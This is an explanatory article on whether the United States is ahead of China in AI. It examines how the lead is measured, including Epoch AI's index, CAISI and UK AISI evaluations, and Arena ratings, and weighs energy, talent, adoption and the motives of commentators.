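# Whether the US is behind other nations in AI, and the argument for letting others move first

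## What it means for a country to be ahead in AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work that normally takes human intelligence, such as writing text or computer code. The United States and China dominate its development, and both governments treat it as a source of economic and military strength. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". Its main goal, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, is "dominance in this global race". People disagree about whether the United States is winning, whether the word "race" fits, and whether a country needs to come first.

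### Models and the companies behind them

Most of the dispute concerns general-purpose AI models. A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, unlike a chess program. Developers train a model by feeding it large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it, called parameters or weights, until its outputs improve. They do not write out its behaviour line by line. Training takes a great deal of *compute*, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train models and run them for customers.

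A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as "particularly capable" general-purpose AI and sets no minimum score. The date matters more than the exact cutoff, because newer models soon overtake older ones. The research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4, which the US company OpenAI released in March 2023, led that index for about a year, but by August 2025 the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5 scored well above it.

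A few private companies build these models. In the United States the leaders are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, followed by Meta and SpaceXAI. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM) among Chinese developers. Europe has developers too, but Alina Polyakova of the Center for European Policy Analysis rates the French company Mistral as mid-tier at best. Governments spend little by comparison. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts Washington's budget for non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, and private US investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024.

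"America leads China" is a statement about companies. By Epoch AI's count, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind. Yet no American company has held first place for long since GPT-4's year at the top. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top spot on the index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay there was about seven weeks. The national lead is steady only because each company that lost the top spot lost it to another American company. The lead also depends on how models are assigned to countries, since Epoch AI lists the models of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, under both the United States and the United Kingdom.

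A ranking from a single day can mislead for the same reason. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September. It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models, as ABC News reported.

A government also has only partial control over a lead that belongs to companies. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk even though, Segal notes, its Claude model was supporting US military operations in Iran at the time. According to Segal, China's Communist Party is clearly in charge of its relationship with AI companies, although the companies' interests and the state's do not always coincide.

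### Four meanings of "ahead"

Polyakova says that who is winning depends on what one measures. People use "ahead" for at least four different things: the best model, the inputs, adoption, and influence over other countries' choices.

Headlines are mostly about *the best model*, meaning which country's companies have the model with the highest test scores. This is the easiest of the four to check, because outsiders can put the same questions to every model on sale. It is less clear how many people need the very best model. The economist Jason Furman, in an interview in Homeland Security News Wire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, wonders whether AI companies are building something like a car with an ever higher top speed, which matters to a racing driver (in AI, someone working on cybersecurity or at the edge of research) but to almost nobody else.

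*Inputs* are the compute, money, energy and talented people that companies need to build and run models. A lead in inputs partly predicts a lead in future models, since it leaves a country better placed to build them. The US has a large lead in compute. Colin Kahl estimates in the Foreign Affairs essay *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that US firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around ten percent. Segal's figures for May 2025, based on the performance of AI chip clusters, are 75 and 15 percent.

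China is ahead in energy. In 2025 it added more than 540 gigawatts of new power capacity, while the United States added 54, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. China also trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, but the United States attracts the most talented of them, so which country leads in talent depends on whether researchers are counted by where they studied or where they work. Analysts at the US think tank CFR therefore decline to name a leader in talent, and warn only against assuming that an American advantage will last.

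*Adoption* is the spread of AI through firms, government and daily life. The argument for its importance is that a model adds nothing to wealth or security until people use it. *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (Just Security, 2025) argues that a country could be the first to build the best models and still gain less wealth and military strength from AI than a country that used it more widely.

*Influence* is the hardest to measure. A country has it when foreign firms and governments build on its models, buy its chips or follow its technical standards, and so have to consider its wishes later. Kahl thinks leadership could split, with US firms ahead in the most advanced AI services while Chinese companies spread slightly weaker and cheaper technology around the world. Segal writes that the European Union, India, Japan and others hope to control some part of AI production themselves so that they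 depend less on Washington and Beijing.

A country can lead on one of these and trail on another. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* ranks the United States first in the world in AI innovation but 21st in adoption, with a little over 30 percent of working-age people using AI. The United Arab Emirates ranks first in adoption, at 70.1 percent, in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), but it has no model competing at the frontier.

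Microsoft counts as a user anyone between 15 and 64 who used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or the like) during the period, so someone who asked a chatbot one question counts as much as someone who redesigned a factory with AI. The company estimates each country's share of users from data on the use of its own software, adjusting for devices the data doesn't cover. Although the United States trails the Emirates, it was ahead of China in Microsoft's previous figures, by 26.3 percent to 15.4, as Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reported.

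The four can also overlap. Many Chinese companies publish *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, and a growing number of American companies rely on them. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the think tank CSIS, points out that this complicates national comparisons. An American firm that runs a Chinese model adds to American adoption and arguably to Chinese influence.

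The US and Chinese governments seem to have different goals in AI. Researchers at JPMorganChase describe a US strategy focused on the most advanced hardware and leading models, and a Chinese strategy that puts more weight on rapid use across the economy and on cheaper models that are good enough. Either country could therefore meet its own goals without meeting the other's.

### Gap, lag and catch-up time

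When people say how far ahead a country is, they usually mean the best model, and they use three quantities that are easy to confuse. An invented example keeps them apart. Countries A and B each have one best model, and the same test scores both:

- January 2030: A's model scores 50, B's scores 40.
- July 2030: A's model scores 60, B's scores 45.
- January 2031: A's model scores 70, B's scores 50.

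The *gap* is the difference between the leader's and the follower's scores on the same date. In January 2031, A scores 70 and B scores 50, so the gap is 20 points. The *lag* is the time since the leader's best model was at the follower's present level. A scored 50 in January 2030, so the lag is twelve months. The *catch-up time* is how long the follower would take to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped improving. B has been gaining ten points a year, and at that rate it would need two years to reach 70.

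The lag depends on how fast the leader moved in the past, but the catch-up time depends on how fast the follower will move in future, so the two can differ. In this case, B is a year behind but would need two years to draw level if A stopped. If B sped up to 40 points a year, it would need only six months, though its lag on the day A stopped would still be twelve months.

Published figures usually give the gap or the lag. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, by four months (the lag) and 8 ECI points (the gap). Neither figure is a catch-up time, which can't be calculated from past scores alone because it requires an assumption about what the follower will do next.

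### What speeds up a follower or slows a leader

That assumption is questionable because the follower's speed depends partly on the leader. The *first mover* is the country or firm that reaches a capability first, and a *follower* reaches it later with the first mover's example to draw on. *Spillover* is knowledge that passes from leader to follower through papers, products, staff, copying or theft. If much of B's pace came from following A's example, B would slow down once A stopped, and two years would be too low an estimate.

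Open-weight release is one form of spillover, since rivals can study the model and build on it. Another is *distillation*, which means training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. It can work without access to the teacher's weights. ABC News reported that the US government has accused Chinese developers of distillation on an industrial scale.

*Export controls* are US limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making tools to China. They are meant to slow China, the follower in AI, by restricting an input, and they change with policy. Kahl recounts that in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell the H200, then its second most powerful chip, to approved customers in China.

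A leader may also choose to slow down. *Pacing* means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is technically possible. It differs from *safety rules*, which are legal duties on developers to test, report, secure or audit their models. Safety rules may delay development, but only as a side effect.

### Whether the US is behind, and whether it needs to be first

Whether the United States is behind in AI is a factual question. The answer depends on what "ahead" means, but for each meaning, evidence can settle the question at least roughly and for a while. Whether the United States needs to be first is a strategic question about what being first is worth, how long the lead lasts, and what a country gives up to get it. Test scores are relevant to that question but can't settle it.

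Politicians tend to merge the two. Senator Chuck Schumer has warned that if America falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere". He was predicting the consequences of falling behind, without saying whether America is. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, has argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment, meaning AI systems that do not quite do what people intend. The size of the American lead should affect how serious each risk is, but knowing it exactly would not settle which risk is greater.

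A country may be ahead in AI and still be wrong to race. Arbel and Tokson accept that American superiority in AI can be of some benefit, but they deny that the benefit is large enough to exempt AI from the cost-benefit analysis applied to every other technology. They also argue that talk of a race obscures other options, including pacing AI development. Their position is compatible with the US leading on every test.

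Being behind is itself a reason to hurry if a country's rival is close to a *decisive strategic advantage*, a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Segal raises a related possibility for the middle powers, that if AI systems become good at improving AI, the gap between leaders and followers could widen until the followers can never close it. If that could not happen, a follower that can copy cheaply may do better to wait.

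In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang calls the American lead in models undisputed, but he doubts that AI will give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. In a passage reproduced by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he argues that both countries should try to "win the AI future" instead of a race. For the United States, that means building more power capacity, reviving manufacturing and working out how companies and workers can use AI. Otherwise, he thinks China might do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck.

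## The case that the US is ahead, from tests of the best models

Dan Wang's "undisputed" is a little too strong. Most groups that tested AI models in 2026 placed the best Chinese ones four to eight months behind the best American ones. But Stanford University's AI Index 2026, a yearly survey of the field, calls the gap between the two countries "effectively closed" and puts it at 2.7 percent. In July 2026 Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, went further, saying "China has caught up in frontier AI". The same month, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American AI policy as at a crossroads because of China's advances.

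Some people measure the gap between US and foreign models in months and others in percentages, but they are often looking at the same models and disagree mostly about how to measure the gap.

### How Epoch AI counts the months

The best-known evidence for an American lead is the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, Epoch AI takes the score of the best Chinese model and finds the last date on which the best American model scored no higher. The time between the two dates is that day's lag. Epoch AI treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point of each other.

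OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024. That 14-month lag was the longest in the series. The shortest was four months, and the average up to December 2025 was seven.

The lag on a single day is much less steady than the three-year average, because a small change in one model's score can shift it. On 1 December 2025, the best Chinese models on the index were from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and scored about 145.3. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 146.8. It led by more than one point, so it counted as better, and the lag was the seven and a half months since its release. If o3 had scored half a point less, the two would have counted as tied, and the lag would have been shorter because it would have run from the release of the next clearly better American model. Half a point is well within Epoch AI's margin of error for o3, which is about two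 points in either direction.

The finding that every frontier model since 2023 was American doesn't depend on the tie rule, because it requires only that an American model always had the top score. On that same day in December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, a comfortable margin of almost nine points over Qwen3.

### Why eight points came out as four months

Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models nearly compares China with the United States, because almost all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026.

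Those two figures seem inconsistent. The frontier has lately risen by about 14 points a year, and at that pace an 8-point gain would take almost seven months.

Most of the discrepancy comes from a generous rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI's scores are approximate, so it re-estimates them many times from random resamples of the test results (a method called bootstrapping). It counts an open model as having plausibly caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of these re-estimates. An open model can meet this standard even if its best estimate is a few points lower. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six.

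The rest probably comes from the uneven pace of the frontier. In late April 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6, and the leader, OpenAI's new GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.4. At 14 points a year, that 7.8-point gap equals between six and seven months. But American models first passed 151.6 in mid-November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so even a strict count gives a lag of just over five months. The lag is shorter because American models gained those points faster than average.

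Four months is therefore a low estimate, and the same data can also give six. Epoch AI's earlier version of this comparison, for January 2023 to October 2025, gave an average of three months, so the comparison doesn't show China catching up.

### The US government's tests

The US Department of Commerce tests AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

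CAISI used nine tests in five areas and combined them with item response theory, a method from the study of school exams. Suppose two pupils each answer half their questions correctly, but one of them sat a much harder paper. A plain average would rate them equal. Item response theory gives each pupil an ability and each question a difficulty, and looks for the values that best fit all the right and wrong answers at once. CAISI treats models as the pupils and test tasks as the questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

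1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The chance of success is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches certainty as ability rises further above difficulty. CAISI weights the five areas equally, then rescales the results so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

On that scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's small models, scored 749, close to the score of DeepSeek's largest model.

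The individual results are more revealing than the total. These are the shares of tasks that each model solved:

| Area | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real code) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
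| Science | FrontierScience (expert-level problems) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

In mathematics and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to the best American model and sometimes ahead of Opus 4.6. The three mathematics tests use problems for strong secondary-school pupils, and every model now solves nearly all of them, so the scores barely distinguish frontier models. Almost all of the American lead comes from hacking tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

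CAISI (2025) found the same pattern half a year earlier, when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi scored 93.1 percent on SMT 2025, a math test, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8 percent. On Cybench, a hacking test, Kimi scored 40 percent, while GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent.

A reader could reasonably conclude from these tables that China has drawn level with the US in answering hard questions, but not in long, practical coding tasks.

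CAISI's next large evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), found a shorter lag of six months. It matched GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. On cyber tasks alone, it matched GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a lag of about four months. The overall lag may really have fallen from eight months to six, but the change may also reflect CAISI's decision to drop ARC-AGI-2, a test on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly.

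### Kimi K3, the strongest evidence that China has caught up

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. Moonshot published results on 35 tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), found that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old at the time.

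Moonshot chose those tests, and 24 of the 35 concern images or "agentic" work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. None concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and they include little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

K3 had no official ECI score at the time, so scaling01 estimated one from the first available results. The estimate was 155.5, with a 90 percent range of 153.9 to 158.2. That puts K3 between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex from February 2026 and GPT-5.4 Pro from March, and implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Fitting smooth trend lines to both countries' models gave a lag of six months.

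The same calculation on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index gave a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months. More than half of the index's weight is on agentic work and short coding problems, where the Chinese models are strongest. scaling01 regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness, not general capability. That seems fair, although most customers pay for everyday usefulness.

On this evidence, Fedasiuk's claim is defensible for coding. K3 was also first on WebDev Arena, where people judge web pages that models built, and it matched Claude Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips. But it was some months behind as an all-round model.

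K3 compared less well with American models in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested it together and published the results a week after its release, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 got to step 17 and the best American models got to step 28.5. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

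In the other test, models try to turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious attacks let the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20.

UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary, and they based their overall cyber rating for K3 on the browser test alone. They also found K3 clearly better than GLM-5.2, the previous month's strongest open-weight model, which on average had reached only step 11 of the network attack. Separately, UK AISI put two open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. So the lag in hacking seems about as long as the general lag, even though the raw scores are far apart.

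### What 2.7 percent and 3 percent mean

Stanford's 2.7 percent figure comes from Arena, a website where people ask two unnamed models the same question and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale used in chess. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one had 1,464, a difference of 39.

Under the Elo formula, the share of votes that the higher-rated model should win is

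1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.556

People comparing the two would therefore prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time, rather than the 50 percent expected if the models were evenly matched. Stanford is right to treat this as a small lead.

Dividing 39 by 1,464 gives 2.7 percent, but that percentage is meaningless because an Elo scale has no true zero. Arena could subtract 1,000 points from every model's score without changing any prediction, and the gap would become 8.4 percent.

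Stanford's report that the lead has changed hands and Epoch AI's finding that it never has can both be true, because they rely on different measures. Stanford's claim rests on Arena ratings, which record which answers people like. Many of the questions are easy enough for any leading model, so tone and layout affect the votes and the top models get similar ratings. One good Chinese release can therefore take first place for a few weeks. Epoch AI combines tests that mostly have right answers, many of them hard, and a model has to do well across a range of them to lead. Kimi K3 took first place on WebDev Arena while trailing by more than four months on scaling01's estimate of its ECI score.

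In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at "around 3 percent, the lowest on record". The figure almost certainly comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the American financial news company, which had published it four days earlier. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the scores behind it. On LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

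LiveBench has a true zero, so it is legitimate to express the gap as 3 percent of the score, but doing so flatters DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If the scores are roughly shares of a perfect 100, the Chinese model fell short by 18.9 points and Anthropic's by 16.6, so the Chinese model lost about 14 percent more marks.

Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for the gap also fell quickly, from about 15 percent early in 2026 to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Some of that is surely real progress. But on any test with a maximum score, the leaders' scores eventually can't rise much further, and the followers then close the gap in points even if they stay the same number of months behind. The comparison also uses only one model from each country. Only three of LiveBench's top fifteen models were Chinese, and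 the best of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, came sixth.

### What could bias the measurements

Developers can train a model on material that closely resembles a public test, which raises its score by more than its general ability. CAISI's results suggest that this affects the comparison a good deal. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's tests, it looked about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests before it saw any results, so it did not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

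The same pattern appears within a single area in GLM-5.2's results. The model scored 75 percent to GPT-5.5's 81 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, but 42 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, which CAISI has never published. Z.ai had placed the model's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Training for the public test could explain the wider gap on PortBench, but its tasks may also be harder and expose a real weakness that SWE-Bench Verified can't.

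American companies train for tests too. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes this as standard at many laboratories, some of which buy training data for the tests where they trail. It argues that Z.ai is under particular pressure to score well because its results directly affect its share price and its ability to raise money. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and concludes that its four-month figure may be too low.

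Comparing only public models also distorts the picture. In spring 2026, it would have left out the strongest American model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had a version of it from 24 February, according to scaling01, and Anthropic announced it in April for limited use. Claude Fable 5, which scores about the same, reached the public in June.

Unreleased American models affect the lag less than they seem to. They widen the gap in capability, but the lag depends on when American models passed the Chinese model's present level. For Kimi K3 that was February or March 2026, though K3 still fell short of Mythos Preview long afterwards. To correct the lag for the time before release, one would need to know when OpenAI's staff first had GPT-5.3 Codex and when Moonshot's staff first had K3. Chinese developers also hold back releases. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai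 delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk.

A Chinese reader would have grounds to distrust CAISI's evaluations, because CAISI belongs to the US government, which wants American AI to win. When CAISI first evaluated DeepSeek in 2025, it announced that it had found "shortcomings and risks", and reported that the models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

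CAISI's methods address part of this. It reproduced some of the Chinese developers' own scores to check that it was running their models properly. It also used a mathematics prompt that Z.ai recommends; scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. And it published results that favour China, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro costing less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests.

The choice of tests is harder to defend as neutral. CAISI gives hacking, where the American lead is widest, the same weight as all of natural science. In its cyber tests, it also ran the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, a version ordinary customers can't get. That is the right way to measure the models' maximum ability, but it doesn't compare the products on sale.

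These objections are weaker because CAISI is not the only source for an American lead. Epoch AI's index, which is not a government product, shows a similar lag, and the UK institute endorsed the results for Kimi K3.

### The lag at the end of 2026

America's lead over China in the rankings grew from 3 points in August 2026 to 18 in late November. In August, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5 at 63, GPT-5.6 Sol at 61, and the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 at 60. In late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47.

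Much of that is because Artificial Analysis had revised its index in the meantime. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 13 points less than Kimi K3 had in August, and it is hard to believe that the model had become worse. New American releases account for some of the rest. OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models above the best Chinese one in November, whereas in July K3 had ranked third in the world.

The estimates in months changed much less. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI report that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article's headline says "up to nine months", but that is a guess about what tighter limits on chips and copying might do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also gives six to seven months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier.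 All three probably rely on Epoch AI's index, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

The lag also averaged about six or seven months from 2023 to 2025. It may have dipped to four or five months when Kimi K3 came out and then grown again, but the methods differ too much to be sure. Over the same year, Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell from 15% to 3%.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian points out that evaluations have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, while people have kept describing China as catching up or winning. She thinks many people look past the test scores to China's electricity, talent and data. Anyone who followed the percentages would also have thought China was about to overtake the US.

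In one week in July, the analyst scaling01 extended the trend lines on both indexes. On Artificial Analysis's index, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, but on the ECI they never would. The size of that disagreement is a reason not to rely on either forecast.

### The other countries

No third country is close to the United States or China. Europe's best entry on Epoch AI's index, in its table to December 2025, is Mistral Medium 3, from the French company Mistral, released in May 2025. It scored 134.9, about level with a Claude model from October 2024. The best Chinese models of the time scored 139.4 and o3 scored 146.8, so Mistral was 4.5 points behind China and about 12 behind the United States. Mistral's score is old and uncertain, with a range of 125 to 136.5. The United Arab Emirates leads the world in AI adoption, but its entry in the table is Falcon-40B, a 2023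 model that scored 102 when GPT-4 had about 126.

Britain's position depends on how one classifies Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but an American owner. In November 2025 DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest ECI score in the world, so counting by headquarters instead of ownership would have put Britain first for a few weeks. Epoch AI used to list it under both countries, but by May 2026 listed it only as American.

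## The case that the US is behind, from energy, open models and adoption

Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, puts China's best models about six months behind America's, which is roughly what the tests show. In October 2026 he said on a podcast run by Norway's sovereign wealth fund that the United States is already losing despite this lead, because China's strategy is to give its products away. Dünya's *Google'ın eski CEO'sundan yapay zeka uyarısı* reports that he expects free and cheap models to do especially well in developing countries. China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026) reports that he told a San Francisco conference on 22 October that most countries would end up using Chinese models.

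Few people who say America is behind dispute the test scores. Some argue that China has more of what companies need to build better models later, such as electricity and researchers. Others argue that the country that uses AI most, or whose models the rest of the world uses, will gain most from it. These arguments need different evidence, and Qian complains in her December 2026 essay that people combine them into a general impression that China is winning.

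### Schmidt, Rudd and Huang

Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister and a scholar of Chinese politics, said in October 2026 that China was "many steps ahead" in bringing AI into the real economy. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, citing cheaper energy and lighter regulation. Nvidia then published a milder statement in which Huang said China was just behind and urged America to win over the world's developers.

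Huang has a commercial interest. Export controls reduce Nvidia's sales in China, and if China is going to win anyway, there is less reason to withhold the chips.

Schmidt's interest is harder to judge. He owns about 1 percent of Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Straits Times' *Eric Schmidt’s Anthropic stake set for huge windfall* (2026) reports that investors expected the company to be valued at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, which would make his stake worth $18 billion to $20 billion. Free Chinese models compete with Anthropic, so he would gain if Washington restricted them. But a shareholder who wanted a high price would be unlikely to announce, the month before the sale, that free rivals were about to take the customers. He also has a political commitment. In 2021 he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, which the Milken Institute's *Eric Schmidt*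 describes as a non-profit working to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness in technology.

American technology companies have warned for years that China will win the AI race, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* connects those warnings to the companies' requests for military contracts and looser regulation. Rudd has no obvious product to sell, but his evidence came partly from Beijing's own plans. A Foreign Affairs article of November 2026, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval summarised in Russian, criticises him for this and argues that the United States leads in adoption.

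None of this makes the claims false, but Schmidt's estimate of China's lag in 2025 looks too high. He says China was one to two years behind that year and has since closed most of the distance. UDN's *Google前執行長：儘管技術落後美國六個月 但大陸正贏得AI大戰* reports that in May 2026 he put the lag at under six months. On Epoch AI's index, however, China had been only about seven months behind on average since 2023.

### Electricity

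China's lead is largest and least disputed in energy. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and in 2025 it added ten times as much new capacity. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article from April 2026, says that China builds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. Data centres use a lot of power, so American companies could one day own chips they don't have the electricity to run.

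Qian replies that China has less electricity per person than the United States, since it generates twice as much for about four times as many people. This is a weak reply, because the power a data centre needs doesn't depend on the country's population. She also points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity. That is a fair point about the total, but China could direct new capacity to data centres.

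Her best reply is that electricity is useless for AI without chips, and China lacks advanced chips and memory. If a Chinese chip needs twice as much electricity as an American one to do the same work, but electricity costs half as much in China, the work costs the same to power in both countries. But if China has only one chip for every five in America, cheap power can't make up for the shortage. Estimates of the two countries' shares of the world's AI compute suggest that America has five to seven times as much as China.

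The United States is not about to run out of power either. American data centres are now reaching a gigawatt, as Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes, and the country added 54 gigawatts of capacity in 2025. That would nominally supply about fifty such data centres, but far fewer in practice, because homes and factories need new power too and solar farms produce nothing at night. China's energy advantage would start to matter if it could make or buy enough good chips, or if American companies had to leave chips idle for lack of power. Those are real possibilities over five or ten years, but much less likely over the next year.

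### Researchers, papers and patents

According to The Cipher Brief, about half of the world's AI researchers come from China. Some well-known ones have returned there from the United States, including Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist.

Qian thinks such cases are misleading. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. People from China made up 35.7 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States that year, so some of the people commentators count as Chinese talent are building American models. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries and have less compute for researchers to test ideas.

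The figure of 87 in 100 shows that emigrants tend to stay, but it doesn't measure how many of China's newest graduates never leave. The models that made DeepSeek known were built largely by people trained in China. Qian also reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. She takes that as a sign of weakness, but one could equally be impressed that so few people got within months of the frontier.

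Degree counts have the same problem. China awarded about 50,000 doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2022, and the United States about 34,000. The Foreign Affairs article responds with a measure of quality, noting that only 38 Chinese universities had at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference in 2023–24, compared with 150 American ones. That shows how widely good teaching has spread in each country, but it's a poor guide to which country has more of the few hundred people who can train a frontier model, since they could all come from a handful of universities.

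China leads in the volume of papers and patents. The Cipher Brief notes that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute ranks China first in 66 of 74 critical technologies. However, the ranking is based on highly cited research papers, and most of the 74 technologies are not AI. According to Stanford's AI Index, China received about 70 percent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2023. Yet the best models of the next three years were not Chinese, so patents are not a good predictor of frontier models. A patent shows only that someone claimed an invention, and OpenAI and Anthropic keep much of their most valuable work out of both patents and papers.

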